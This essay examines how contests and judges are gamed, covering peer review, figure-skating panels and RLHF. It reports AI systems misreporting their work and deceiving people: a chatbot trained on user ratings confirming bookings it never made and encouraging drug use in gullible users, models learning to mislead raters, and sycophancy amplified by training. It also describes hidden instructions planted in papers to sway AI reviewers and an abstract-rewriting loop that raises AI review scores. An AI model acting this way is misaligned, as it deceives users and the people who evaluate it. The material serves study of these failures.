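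ICLR's handling of invented references in 2026 is a better model. Its software often flagged genuine references, such as papers whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people checked each flagged submission before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal. Accusations of collusion need at least as much care, because investigators have to infer an agreement between two people, whereas they can look up a reference. A statistical flag should start an investigation or bring in an extra reviewer, and a penalty should require evidence such as messages.

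### When authors must review

ICLR's 2027 author guidelines require people who submit papers to help review them. Nobody may be an author of more than 20 papers, and anyone with three or more must review at least six. Each paper also needs an author who will review at least three papers and has already published at a recognised venue, though authors may submit one paper without such a colleague. The conference may reject papers by reviewers who miss their deadlines.

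ICLR introduced the limits because reviewers couldn't keep up. It said that about 20% of the previous year's submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and that these papers did much worse than the rest. It admitted that the rules also give established researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on. The limit of 20 restricts this practice but doesn't prevent it.

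These rules weaken the case for partitioning. If nearly all established authors must review, organisers can't easily excuse the people whose many co-authors connect the groups. The proof that reviewers gain nothing from sabotage also assumes that they care only about the current round. Under the new rules, a low mark can keep a newcomer from qualifying and so limit how much they can submit next year, when they might be in the reviewer's own group.

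In Li and colleagues' simulations, established authors' advantage over newcomers depended on how long one acceptance qualified someone to review. Lengthening that period from five review cycles to 24 narrowed the gap in acceptance rates from 0.9 to 0.5 percentage points when everyone was honest, but widened it from 2.7 to 3.2 points when there was collusion and sabotage. With the five-cycle period, 77% of ring members kept their right to review, compared with 63% of others. ICLR's rule sets no expiry date for the qualification.

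Asking authors to rank their own papers would still work, but it would help established authors most, since a newcomer limited to one paper has nothing to rank. Penalties would become stronger because a colluder with 20 papers could lose all of them, but someone wrongly accused could lose just as many. The duty to review adds little protection by itself, since a reviewer can fulfill it by submitting a dishonest review on time.

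Randomised assignment, which limits each reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper, is the most reliable procedure because its guarantee doesn't depend on what reviewers want or how many papers they have. In a small speciality, however, a limit low enough to stop a collusion ring would send papers to people who don't understand them. ICLR 2027 still uses bids, so a limit would address a risk that compulsory reviewing doesn't remove.

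## What changes when human judges hand their work to AI?

Conferences that make authors review papers can't easily make them read those papers. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers submitted 76,139 reviews, about four each. Suppose a careful review takes five hours and a language model can produce a review in ten minutes. A reviewer who delegates four reviews saves more than 19 hours and keeps the same right to submit papers. Most of the harm falls on the authors under review.

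Area chairs may not notice when a reviewer has had AI write a review, because the review can look diligent. Raters in a study by Goldberg and colleagues thought padded reviews covered more than short ones with the same content, and a model can write a long, orderly review of almost any paper.

When reviewers delegate to AI, an author who guesses which model a reviewer will use can also have it score 20 drafts, then submit the one that scored best. An author can't do this with an anonymous human reviewer. Private testing on Arena is similar, except that the developer has to wait for people to vote.

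### How many reviews do models write?

Carnegie Mellon researcher Graham Neubig became suspicious of ICLR 2026 reviews that were unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. He offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference for AI-generated text. Pangram, which sells software to detect such text, took up the offer and screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

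*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half. If the reviews classified as fully AI-generated were spread at random, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance of getting at least one of them.

Pangram estimated its detector's false-alarm rate by running it on reviews from 2022. The detector labelled about 1 in 1,000 of them as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would account for only about eight of the 15,899 reviews flagged as fully AI-generated.

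But the 2022 reviews can't show how often the detector mistakes a human review polished with AI for one written by AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 works, reports that Saha and colleagues tested commercial detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they sometimes made this mistake. The 21% may therefore be somewhat too high. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result, and it urges conferences in its post to adopt AI detection.

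ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. It called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect" and treated a flag as one possible sign of a poor review, not as proof of an offence. Its rules allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

Emi argues that many reviewers did not read the paper and form their own opinion before letting a model write the review. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and polishing the prose shouldn't change the score. But reviewers who delegate could also be more lenient. Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024, which rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, they found AI-assisted reviews slightly more generous.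 Papers that received an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers that didn't. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

### How ICML caught reviewers

ICML 2026 had two policies on AI in reviewing. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had said they preferred it or that either was fine.

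To catch violations, Agarwal and colleagues hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission that software would read but a person wouldn't see. The instruction was for a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the odds against any given pair were more than ten billion to one. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction over 80% of the time.

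A person then checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. This test looks for words that an honest reviewer would have almost no reason to write, whereas general detectors rely on a review's style to identify its origin.

The test caught 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each reviewer's reviews had failed the test.

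Agarwal and colleagues first wrote that the 497 rejected papers belonged to 506 "reciprocal reviewers", authors who were designated to review in return for a submission. On 26 March they corrected this number to 398. All 506 people had broken the policy, but 108 of them were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so ICML had no paper of theirs to reject under this rule. The penalty covered only papers that relied on the offender's reviewing, whereas ICML threatens cascading rejections for collusion.

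The 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, but that doesn't contradict Pangram's 21%. ICML tested only for violations of Policy A, while the total includes reviews under Policy B. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the model's output. The organisers thought it might catch only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the answer.

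### Hidden instructions to the reviewer

Authors had used the same trick for a different purpose. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, a July 2025 audit by Lin found 18 preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, often in white or microscopic type. Most were requests for a favourable assessment or for particular content in the review. In controlled experiments, such instructions have raised scores and led AI reviewers to report fewer weaknesses, though some models are much less susceptible than others.

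A hidden instruction is clearly gaming, since it does nothing for a human reader. It is also fairly easy to catch by comparing the visible text with the text that software extracts from the file. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, treats the practice as collusion and can reject a paper for it.

### Rewriting the abstract

An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewrote only the abstracts of 100 papers. Forty had been rejected from ICLR 2025, 40 were rejected AI-generated papers from another conference, and 20 had been published in Nature Communications.

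Their program usually worked as follows:

1. A language model writes four new versions of the abstract.
2. An AI reviewer reviews the paper six times with each version.
3. The program keeps the version with the highest average score, if it beats the current one.
4. It repeats this for five rounds, trying 20 versions in all.

One strategy preserved the abstract's meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third exaggerated the paper's contribution. The researchers compared eight AI reviews of the original paper with eight of the altered version. They counted the change as a success if the average score rose and a statistical test showed less than a 5% probability of a rise that large occurring by chance.

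At least one of the three strategies succeeded on about 38% of the rejected papers. Luck could account for successes on at most 15% of papers, since each strategy had up to a 5% chance of a false success. Among the successes, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 when the reviewer was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and by 0.88 when it was OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini. The average gain over all the papers would be smaller. The success rate was highest, at more than 50%, for papers that the AI reviewer had initially rejected.

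After the abstracts were changed, the AI reviewers' marks for soundness and contribution rose more than their marks for presentation, even though changing an abstract cannot make an experiment sounder. The abstract made up about 3.5% of each paper.

The attack cost about $1 and took five minutes. An abstract tuned on one model often worked on another, though less reliably, so an author doesn't need to know which model a reviewer uses. The attack worked less well on the journal articles, which were about twice as long as the conference papers. It succeeded on 20% of them with Gemini. With GPT 5.4 Mini it succeeded on 5%, or one article in 20, which is no better than chance.

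Reframing the whole paper can have larger effects. Yang and colleagues kept the scientific evidence fixed and repeatedly revised the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. Wang, Li and colleagues report that this succeeded 75.1% of the time across three models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Changes to the discussion of related work and to the analysis were especially effective. The AI reviewers sometimes softened or dropped their criticism of a weakness that was still there. In a similar experiment, Baumann and colleagues raised scores by an average of 0.45 points.

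Some of this may be honest adaptation. A better account of earlier research can help a careful reader see what is new in a paper. But the program in the abstract experiment checks only whether a version scores higher, not whether it is clearer or more accurate. The versions it kept from the second strategy were also slightly less fluent than the originals by a standard statistical measure, so better prose probably doesn't explain their success.

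### What sways an AI reviewer?

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one feature at a time. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, split equally among rejected papers and the three grades of accepted paper, and had two models score them out of 10. The table shows the average change in score.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer told the paper came from a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
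| Reviewer told it came from a little-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident reply to the review, with no new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

The reply is the most useful of these to a dishonest author. It raised the scores of about four in five papers and lowered none. A human reviewer may also give in to an insistent author, but might instead get annoyed and hold firm.

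Cautious wording lowered scores, which penalises authors for admitting uncertainty. Bold wording didn't raise scores, so an author gains nothing by exaggerating a claim that is already stated plainly. The institution's name also affected scores, but the experimenters put it in their instructions to the model, which authors can't do when the conference hides their names.

### Is a model easier to fool than a tired human?

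A model has some advantages as a judge. It doesn't get bored after reviewing several papers, and if it has no paper in the contest, it has no incentive to mark down rivals. Authors can't befriend it at a conference or threaten its career. Delegating reviews to AI could therefore weaken collusion rings, provided the person who submits the review doesn't change the verdict.

Models can also find real faults. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists assess reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review, according to Wang, Li and colleagues. But the model's individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human ones did.

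Three reviewers who paste a paper into the same model will make much the same mistake, whereas three tired people tend to make different ones. Averaging the reviewers' marks won't remove a shared mistake, and an author who discovers it can exploit it in all three reviews.

A model's list of plausible criticisms also doesn't show that it would notice a broken argument. Dycke and Gurevych edited 133 accepted papers, sometimes removing the support for a scientific claim and sometimes making only surface changes. Wang, Li and colleagues report that the AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit.

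Stricter instructions mostly make AI judges more severe, rather than better at telling good work from bad. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models judge 327 research proposals that experts had also assessed. The models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals under ordinary instructions and about 15% under harsher ones. But a combined measure of how well they recognised both sound and unsound proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so the harsher judges must also have rejected many sound proposals.

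Asking a judge to choose between two proposals avoids the problem of severity, since the judge has to prefer one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, all written by an AI model. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test included only pairs on which the researchers held strong opinions and scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other.

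The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77% by checking the choices against scores from researchers in a different discussion pair. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but the results are too imprecise to rank the models reliably. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement of this kind.

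A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models apparently couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more effort. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each one answered it.

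Nobody wrote these proposals to fool a judge, so the test doesn't measure gaming directly. But gaming is more worthwhile when a judge's scores barely depend on quality. In the ten-hour example, contestants did honest work once polish earned only 0.9 points an hour, because real work earned one. If a new judge gives only half a point for an hour of real work, contestants again score higher by polishing, even though polish still earns 0.9 points an hour.

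A proper comparison would also have human reviewers rate the original and rewritten papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume in defining their attack that people would rate both versions about equally, but people also respond to framing. Even so, a reviewer who pastes papers into a public model is probably easier to game than one who skims them, because authors can test drafts on the model as often as they like.

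A conference that runs its own AI reviewer can limit the damage. In 2026, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review included no score or recommendation that authors could try to raise. Conferences can also ask for evidence that is harder to improve by rewriting. Wang, Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors who had only the paper reached the right verdict 55% of the time, while those who also had the code, logs and records of a program's run did so 82% of the time.

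## Does anonymity keep judges honest?

Human judges, unlike AI reviewers, can face bribes and threats, so organisers often try to protect them with secrecy. A contest can hide contestants' names from the judges, judges' names from the contestants, or each judge's marks from the public. Each kind of secrecy makes some forms of gaming harder and others easier to get away with.

| What the contest hides | Gaming it obstructs | Gaming it shelters |
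|---|---|---|
| Contestants' names, from judges | Favouring friends, compatriots or famous names | Deals between people who secretly tell each other which entry is theirs |
| Judges' names, from contestants | Bribes, threats and revenge for low marks | Sabotage by a rival to whom the contestant would have objected |
| Each judge's marks, from the public | Vote trading, because the partners can't check who kept the deal | Favouritism that outsiders could have found in the marks |

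Skaters can't hide from their judges, so figure skating has experimented mainly with the marks.

### What figure skating hid

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian skating pair beat a Canadian pair, and the French judge Marie-Reine Le Gougne said that her country's skating federation had pressured her to favour the Russians. The Canadians later received a duplicate gold medal. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* reports that the International Skating Union (ISU) voted to change its judging system four months after Le Gougne's statement.

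The ISU stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. The official reason, Sportcal reported, was to reduce the risk of outside influence on judges. When marks are anonymous, a judge who agrees to trade votes can break the deal without the partner knowing, just as a secret ballot lets a bribed voter vote as they please.

Anonymity protects against vote trading less well on a small panel than in an election. If a judge promises to give a skater a 10 and the score sheet contains no 10, the judge's partner in the deal knows that the judge broke the promise. But if two judges promise a 10 and only one 10 appears, each can blame the other.

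### Zitzewitz's two studies

In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, the economist Zitzewitz (2006) compared figure skating with ski jumping by measuring how much higher judges scored their own countries' athletes than the rest of the panel did. All the judges had watched the same performance, so the athlete's skill could not explain the difference. Judges in both sports favoured their compatriots.

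Ski jumping and skating differed in how the other judges on the panel behaved. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, Zitzewitz (2014) reported that a ski jumper with a compatriot on the panel got a higher mark from that judge and slightly lower ones from the other four, which cancelled the advantage. A skater with a compatriot on the panel got higher marks from the other judges too, and most of the benefit came from them. Skaters also gained when a compatriot judged a different event. Zitzewitz took this as evidence of vote trading.

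He also found that the two sports gave judges different career incentives. Ski jumping's international federation chose the Olympic judges and tended to pick the least biased. In skating, national federations chose them and tended to pick the most biased. Ski jumping judges showed less favouritism at minor competitions than at major ones, perhaps to protect their chances of an Olympic place, while skating judges showed more at minor competitions.

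In his second study, Zitzewitz found that judging biases in skating grew by about 20% after the ISU introduced anonymity. Researchers could no longer compare a named judge's marks with the other judges', but they could still compare a skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. The difference in scores includes both the compatriot's own favouritism and any help from other judges. The ISU had also changed the scoring system and the panel size, so the 20% can't be attributed to anonymity alone, but the reforms as a whole hadn't fixed the bias.

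The evidence for vote trading is weaker than the evidence for favouritism. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, point out that a federation may send a judge when it expects its skater to do well. The other judges' high scores can then look generous when the skater is just having a good season. In data from 2016 to 2026, the apparent generosity shrank substantially once they controlled for signs of quality such as past results and the skater's choreographer. This doesn't rule out vote trading before 2002, when the sport had different rules, but it shows how comparing panels can mislead.

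### Random panels and trimmed means

After 2002 the ISU also counted only nine of the twelve judges' marks, chosen at random. A biased judge's mark then had a three-in-four chance of counting, but if counted, it made up one-ninth of the average instead of one-twelfth. Since $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{12}$, the judge's expected influence did not change.

The lottery did add random error. In women's events since 2016, judges' totals for a free skate have had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. With that spread, dropping three judges at random would typically move the average by about 0.6 points. The statistician Jay Emerson noticed a case in which the lottery had changed who won a medal. The ISU then apparently began scrambling the order of marks on score sheets, and Zitzewitz thought the only possible purpose was to make such cases harder to find.

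A trimmed mean drops extreme marks before averaging the rest. Figure skating now drops the highest and lowest of nine marks. Suppose nine honest judges would give 7.50, 7.75, 7.75, 8.00, 8.00, 8.00, 8.25, 8.25 and 8.50.

| What the judges do | Plain average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| All nine are honest | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| One raises an 8.00 to 8.25 | 8.03 | 8.04 |
| One raises an 8.00 to 10 | 8.22 | 8.07 |
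| Two raise an 8.00 to 10 | 8.44 | 8.36 |

Trimming works well against one judge who gives a 10, because it removes the 10 and the score rises only because the 8.50 now counts. If two judges give 10s, one of the 10s still counts. Together they raise the score five times as much as one judge does alone, compared with twice as much under a plain average, so trimming gives a biased judge a stronger reason to find a partner. Zitzewitz suggested in 2006 that skating's heavy trimming may have contributed to vote trading.

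Trimming also misses small favours. A judge who adds a quarter of a point stays within the normal range, and each remaining mark counts for slightly more because only seven are left. Liu and Shen found that judges gave compatriots an average bonus of 1.82% of the scale on the marks for artistry and skating skills, or 0.18 on a ten-point mark. They calculate that trimming removes only a small part of a bonus that size.

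Dropping the highest and lowest scores may reduce favouritism by changing how judges score. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. The sport averaged the scores of all five judges until the 2018/19 season, when it switched to six or seven judges and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges scored compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did, by 0.43 points out of 100 in men's events and 0.58 in women's. Afterwards, they scored compatriot men 0.10 points lower and compatriot women 0.21 points higher. With controls for the performance and the judge, the earlier favouritism was statistically significant and the later favouritism generally wasn't.

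One likely reason is embarrassment, because the results sheet crosses out the discarded scores and anyone can find out which judge gave them. An automatic alert for unusually large gaps between judges, introduced soon afterwards, may have helped too. If embarrassment is the reason, anonymity makes trimming less effective, because an anonymous judge loses no reputation when a score is crossed out.

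### Naming the judges again

In 2014 the ISU's members voted 30 to 24 in favor of ending anonymous judging, short of the two-thirds majority they needed, according to the skating writer Smith. South Korea voted to keep anonymity, although it had presented a petition with two million signatures against the result of that year's Olympic women's event. The members abolished anonymity in 2016, International Figure Skating reported.

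Liu and Shen collected ten seasons of marks from after anonymity ended, in which 620 judges made 206,983 judgements of whole performances. The average bonus for a compatriot, as a percentage of a scale based on the season's best scores, fell from 2.43% in the first two seasons to 1.92% and then to 1.44% from 2021/22. The data don't cover the anonymous period, so they can't show whether naming judges caused an immediate drop. The later falls coincided with tighter monitoring and with the suspension of judges for national bias, two of them over the 2018 Olympics. The scoring rules also changed in 2018.

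Other evidence on publishing marks is mixed. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025), a review of 68 works, reports that publishing marks seems to have reduced favouritism in ski jumping. A study of figure skating by Fang and Ho found no such effect, but it didn't account for some judges being generous to everyone.

Publishing judges' names with their marks has at least let outsiders investigate the judges' motives. In events where skaters drew their starting positions at random, Liu and Shen found that judges gave compatriots a smaller bonus the later they skated. Neither a shared taste in skating nor familiarity with the skater should depend on the draw, so at least a fifth of the bonus must have some other cause. Strategy is a plausible one, because a judge marking an early skater doesn't yet know how large a favour the compatriot will need.

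Judges also marked down their compatriots' rivals. In the second half of a competition, they lowered a rival's score by about 0.26% of the scale if the rival skated soon after the judge's compatriot and the compatriot still had a chance of a good place. They imposed no such penalty when the compatriot was out of contention. A single penalty is small, but several judges on a panel may have a reason to impose one.

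Liu and Shen redrew the figure skating panels for the 2026 Winter Olympics under the official rules and estimated new scores to see how much the choice of judges mattered. The ice dance title went to a different couple in 45% to 57% of the redraws, and the women's title went to a different skater in 20% to 27%. Honest disagreement between judges may account for some of these changes. Liu and Shen recommend keeping the leading skaters' federations off the judging panel where possible, which would address the conflict of interest directly.

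### Hiding names in peer review

Conferences can keep authors anonymous as well as reviewers. In a 2017 experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues gave each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names made reviewers more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from leading universities and companies.

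Hiding names therefore reduces one kind of impression, but it doesn't stop collusion rings. It may even help them, because honest reviewers can't see that an enthusiastic colleague is the author's friend. The organisers still need to know everyone's identity to check for conflicts of interest.

### What happened when the names came out

The OpenReview leak of November 2025 showed that anonymity had been protecting reviewers from pressure. ICLR learned of the software bug that exposed their names at 10:09 a.m. on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but the names were already circulating by noon. The next morning the organisers found that one person had posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. Reviewers then reported feeling pressured to change their scores.

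ICLR froze the reviews on the first afternoon. The organisers had heard that people might have exploited the bug since 11 November, so they couldn't trust any score changed during the discussion. They restored the reviews from before the discussion because starting again with new reviewers would have been too much work. Restoring them also erased honest changes reviewers had made after reading the authors' replies, so the new area chairs had to work out what would probably have happened without the leak. They could consult two colleagues about difficult cases.

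ICLR later reported that reviewers' opinions and acceptances were related in much the same way as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. The finding is reassuring about the conference as a whole but is little evidence about individual papers, since a few corrupt decisions would hardly change the overall pattern. The organisers also didn't publish the number of collusion attempts, so nobody can compare the leak's effects with the amount of collusion that secrecy normally hides.

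The same leak did much less damage at ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for computational linguistics conferences. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) called the impact "very minor" because reviewers had already finalised nearly all their reviews. With so few scores still open to change, pressure on reviewers could have affected few decisions.

Publishing reviewers' names after the decisions wouldn't be safe either, because retaliation can come later. A junior researcher who rejects a senior one's paper may need that person's goodwill for years. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* warned people against using the leaked names to retaliate, in person or online.

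### How much secrecy a contest needs

Secrecy protects judges from pressure and retaliation, but it also hides their favours from the people best placed to find them. Organisers can examine the records, but the International Skating Union's treatment of its score sheets is a good reason not to rely on organisers alone. A conference could let independent researchers study its bids and reviews in confidence, without exposing reviewers to angry authors.

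Such researchers would have a harder task than those who study skating. Liu and Shen had an average of 334 performances per judge over ten seasons, and they still warn against using their estimates as evidence against particular judges. ICLR's reviewers wrote about four reviews each in 2026. A skating judge's nationality is also public, while friendships between authors and reviewers often aren't. Skating is otherwise a fairly good guide to peer review, since both rely on marks from a few experts who may have a stake in the result.

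The skating evidence is a much poorer guide to Arena, which hides models' names until after the vote. One skating judge gives a ninth of the marks, while one Arena voter casts a tiny fraction of the votes. Most voters have no judging career to protect, so publishing their names would deter few of them and take away everyone's privacy. Trimming extreme scores wouldn't help either, because a dishonest vote for model A looks the same as an honest one. The skating evidence applies better to the companies that enter models and the people who run the site, whose conduct outsiders can check only if Arena publishes its votes and testing records.

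## Do AI models trained on human approval game their judges?

AI companies, authors and skating federations can decide to game a judge, but in RLHF the contestant is the model, which can end up gaming its raters without anyone deciding that it should.

When a model is trained on human approval, its answers are the contest entries and the raters are the judges. Each update makes answers like the winning one more likely. An author who wins with a padded paper can still write the next one honestly, but a model can't choose whether to change, because every update moves it towards whatever its raters rewarded.

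### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people to choose the better of two short clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour. One simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball ended up between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the raters approved. The researchers then added visual cues to help raters judge depth.

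While trying out movements, the program sometimes put the hand in front of the ball. Raters preferred those clips, so training made the movement more common, even though the program had no concept of a camera or a rater. The movement was probably also much easier to find by chance than a firm grip.

The same thing can happen with flattery. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's view even when the view is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before training, and $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, then the ideal result of training is

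$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}.$$

In this formula, which has no term for motive, $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the model agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters like to hear that they are right, so they give an answer that agrees one point more than a correction.

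| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 83% |

The formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so if the model had never agreed with the false belief, the share would have stayed at zero. A model that gives the correct answer nearly all of the probability therefore has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

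Choosing among finished answers has a similar effect without changing the model. Many developers have a model write several answers and show the user the one that the reward model scores highest, much as private testing selects the highest-scoring of several variants. In the example, if every answer that agrees outscores every correction, the highest-scoring of four answers will agree with the user 59% of the time, and the highest-scoring of ten 89%.

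Light training can also give false reassurance. Suppose corrections always score one point, while nine in ten answers that agree score zero and the tenth is charming enough to score five. Agreement then averages only half a point, and light training ($\beta = 0.1$) slightly lowers the share of answers that agree, from 20% to 19.4%. Stronger training ($\beta = 1$) raises that share to 59% because it favors the rare charming answers much more heavily.

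Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop such answers from becoming more common. In the first example the penalty would be one point. Across several models and sets of prompts, they found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this bias predicted whether sycophancy would rise. Like Arena's style control, the penalty works only against a fault that somebody has already noticed and can measure. It also must not penalise answers that agree with users who are right.

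### Wrong answers that convince people

Sycophantic models exploit raters' preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also learn during training to exploit what raters fail to notice.

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

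The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using one reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such questions and another that imitated votes from Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| | Reading, judged arguments | Reading, Arena votes | Programming |
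|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' answers more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. Readers had two options and chose wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

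Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but after training the inventions were more convincing, and the arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so students had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs now often passed. One such program passed every test that the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version from before training. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

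The reading experiment behind this result had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut off most of each story during training. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models were never given the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

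They then reran the version based on Arena votes, this time with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model and its judge read the story. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem, since the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The software also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

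The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help checking an argument. Chandna's team reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study.

In the ten-hour example, the contestant chose between real work and polish by comparing how much an hour of each would raise the score. A judge who can't see the story gives no credit for real work, so the model could raise its score only by sounding right. Once the judge could see the story, accuracy raised the score, and training made the model more accurate. Wen and colleagues' control run is consistent with this. When they rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

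The study is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads raters. It is better evidence that people can be fooled, because a model tuned to please a judge without the passage still fooled readers who had it.

### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which users provide for free. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' clicks has already made a real product misleading. One of them, Micah Carroll, had earlier helped lead an experiment on this kind of training, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Other AI models played the users of a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

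In one setting, the chatbot had to make a booking, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was confirming bookings it had never made. Sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, or suggested that the user might not want to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, users talked about personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the profiles of those users contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else sound advice.

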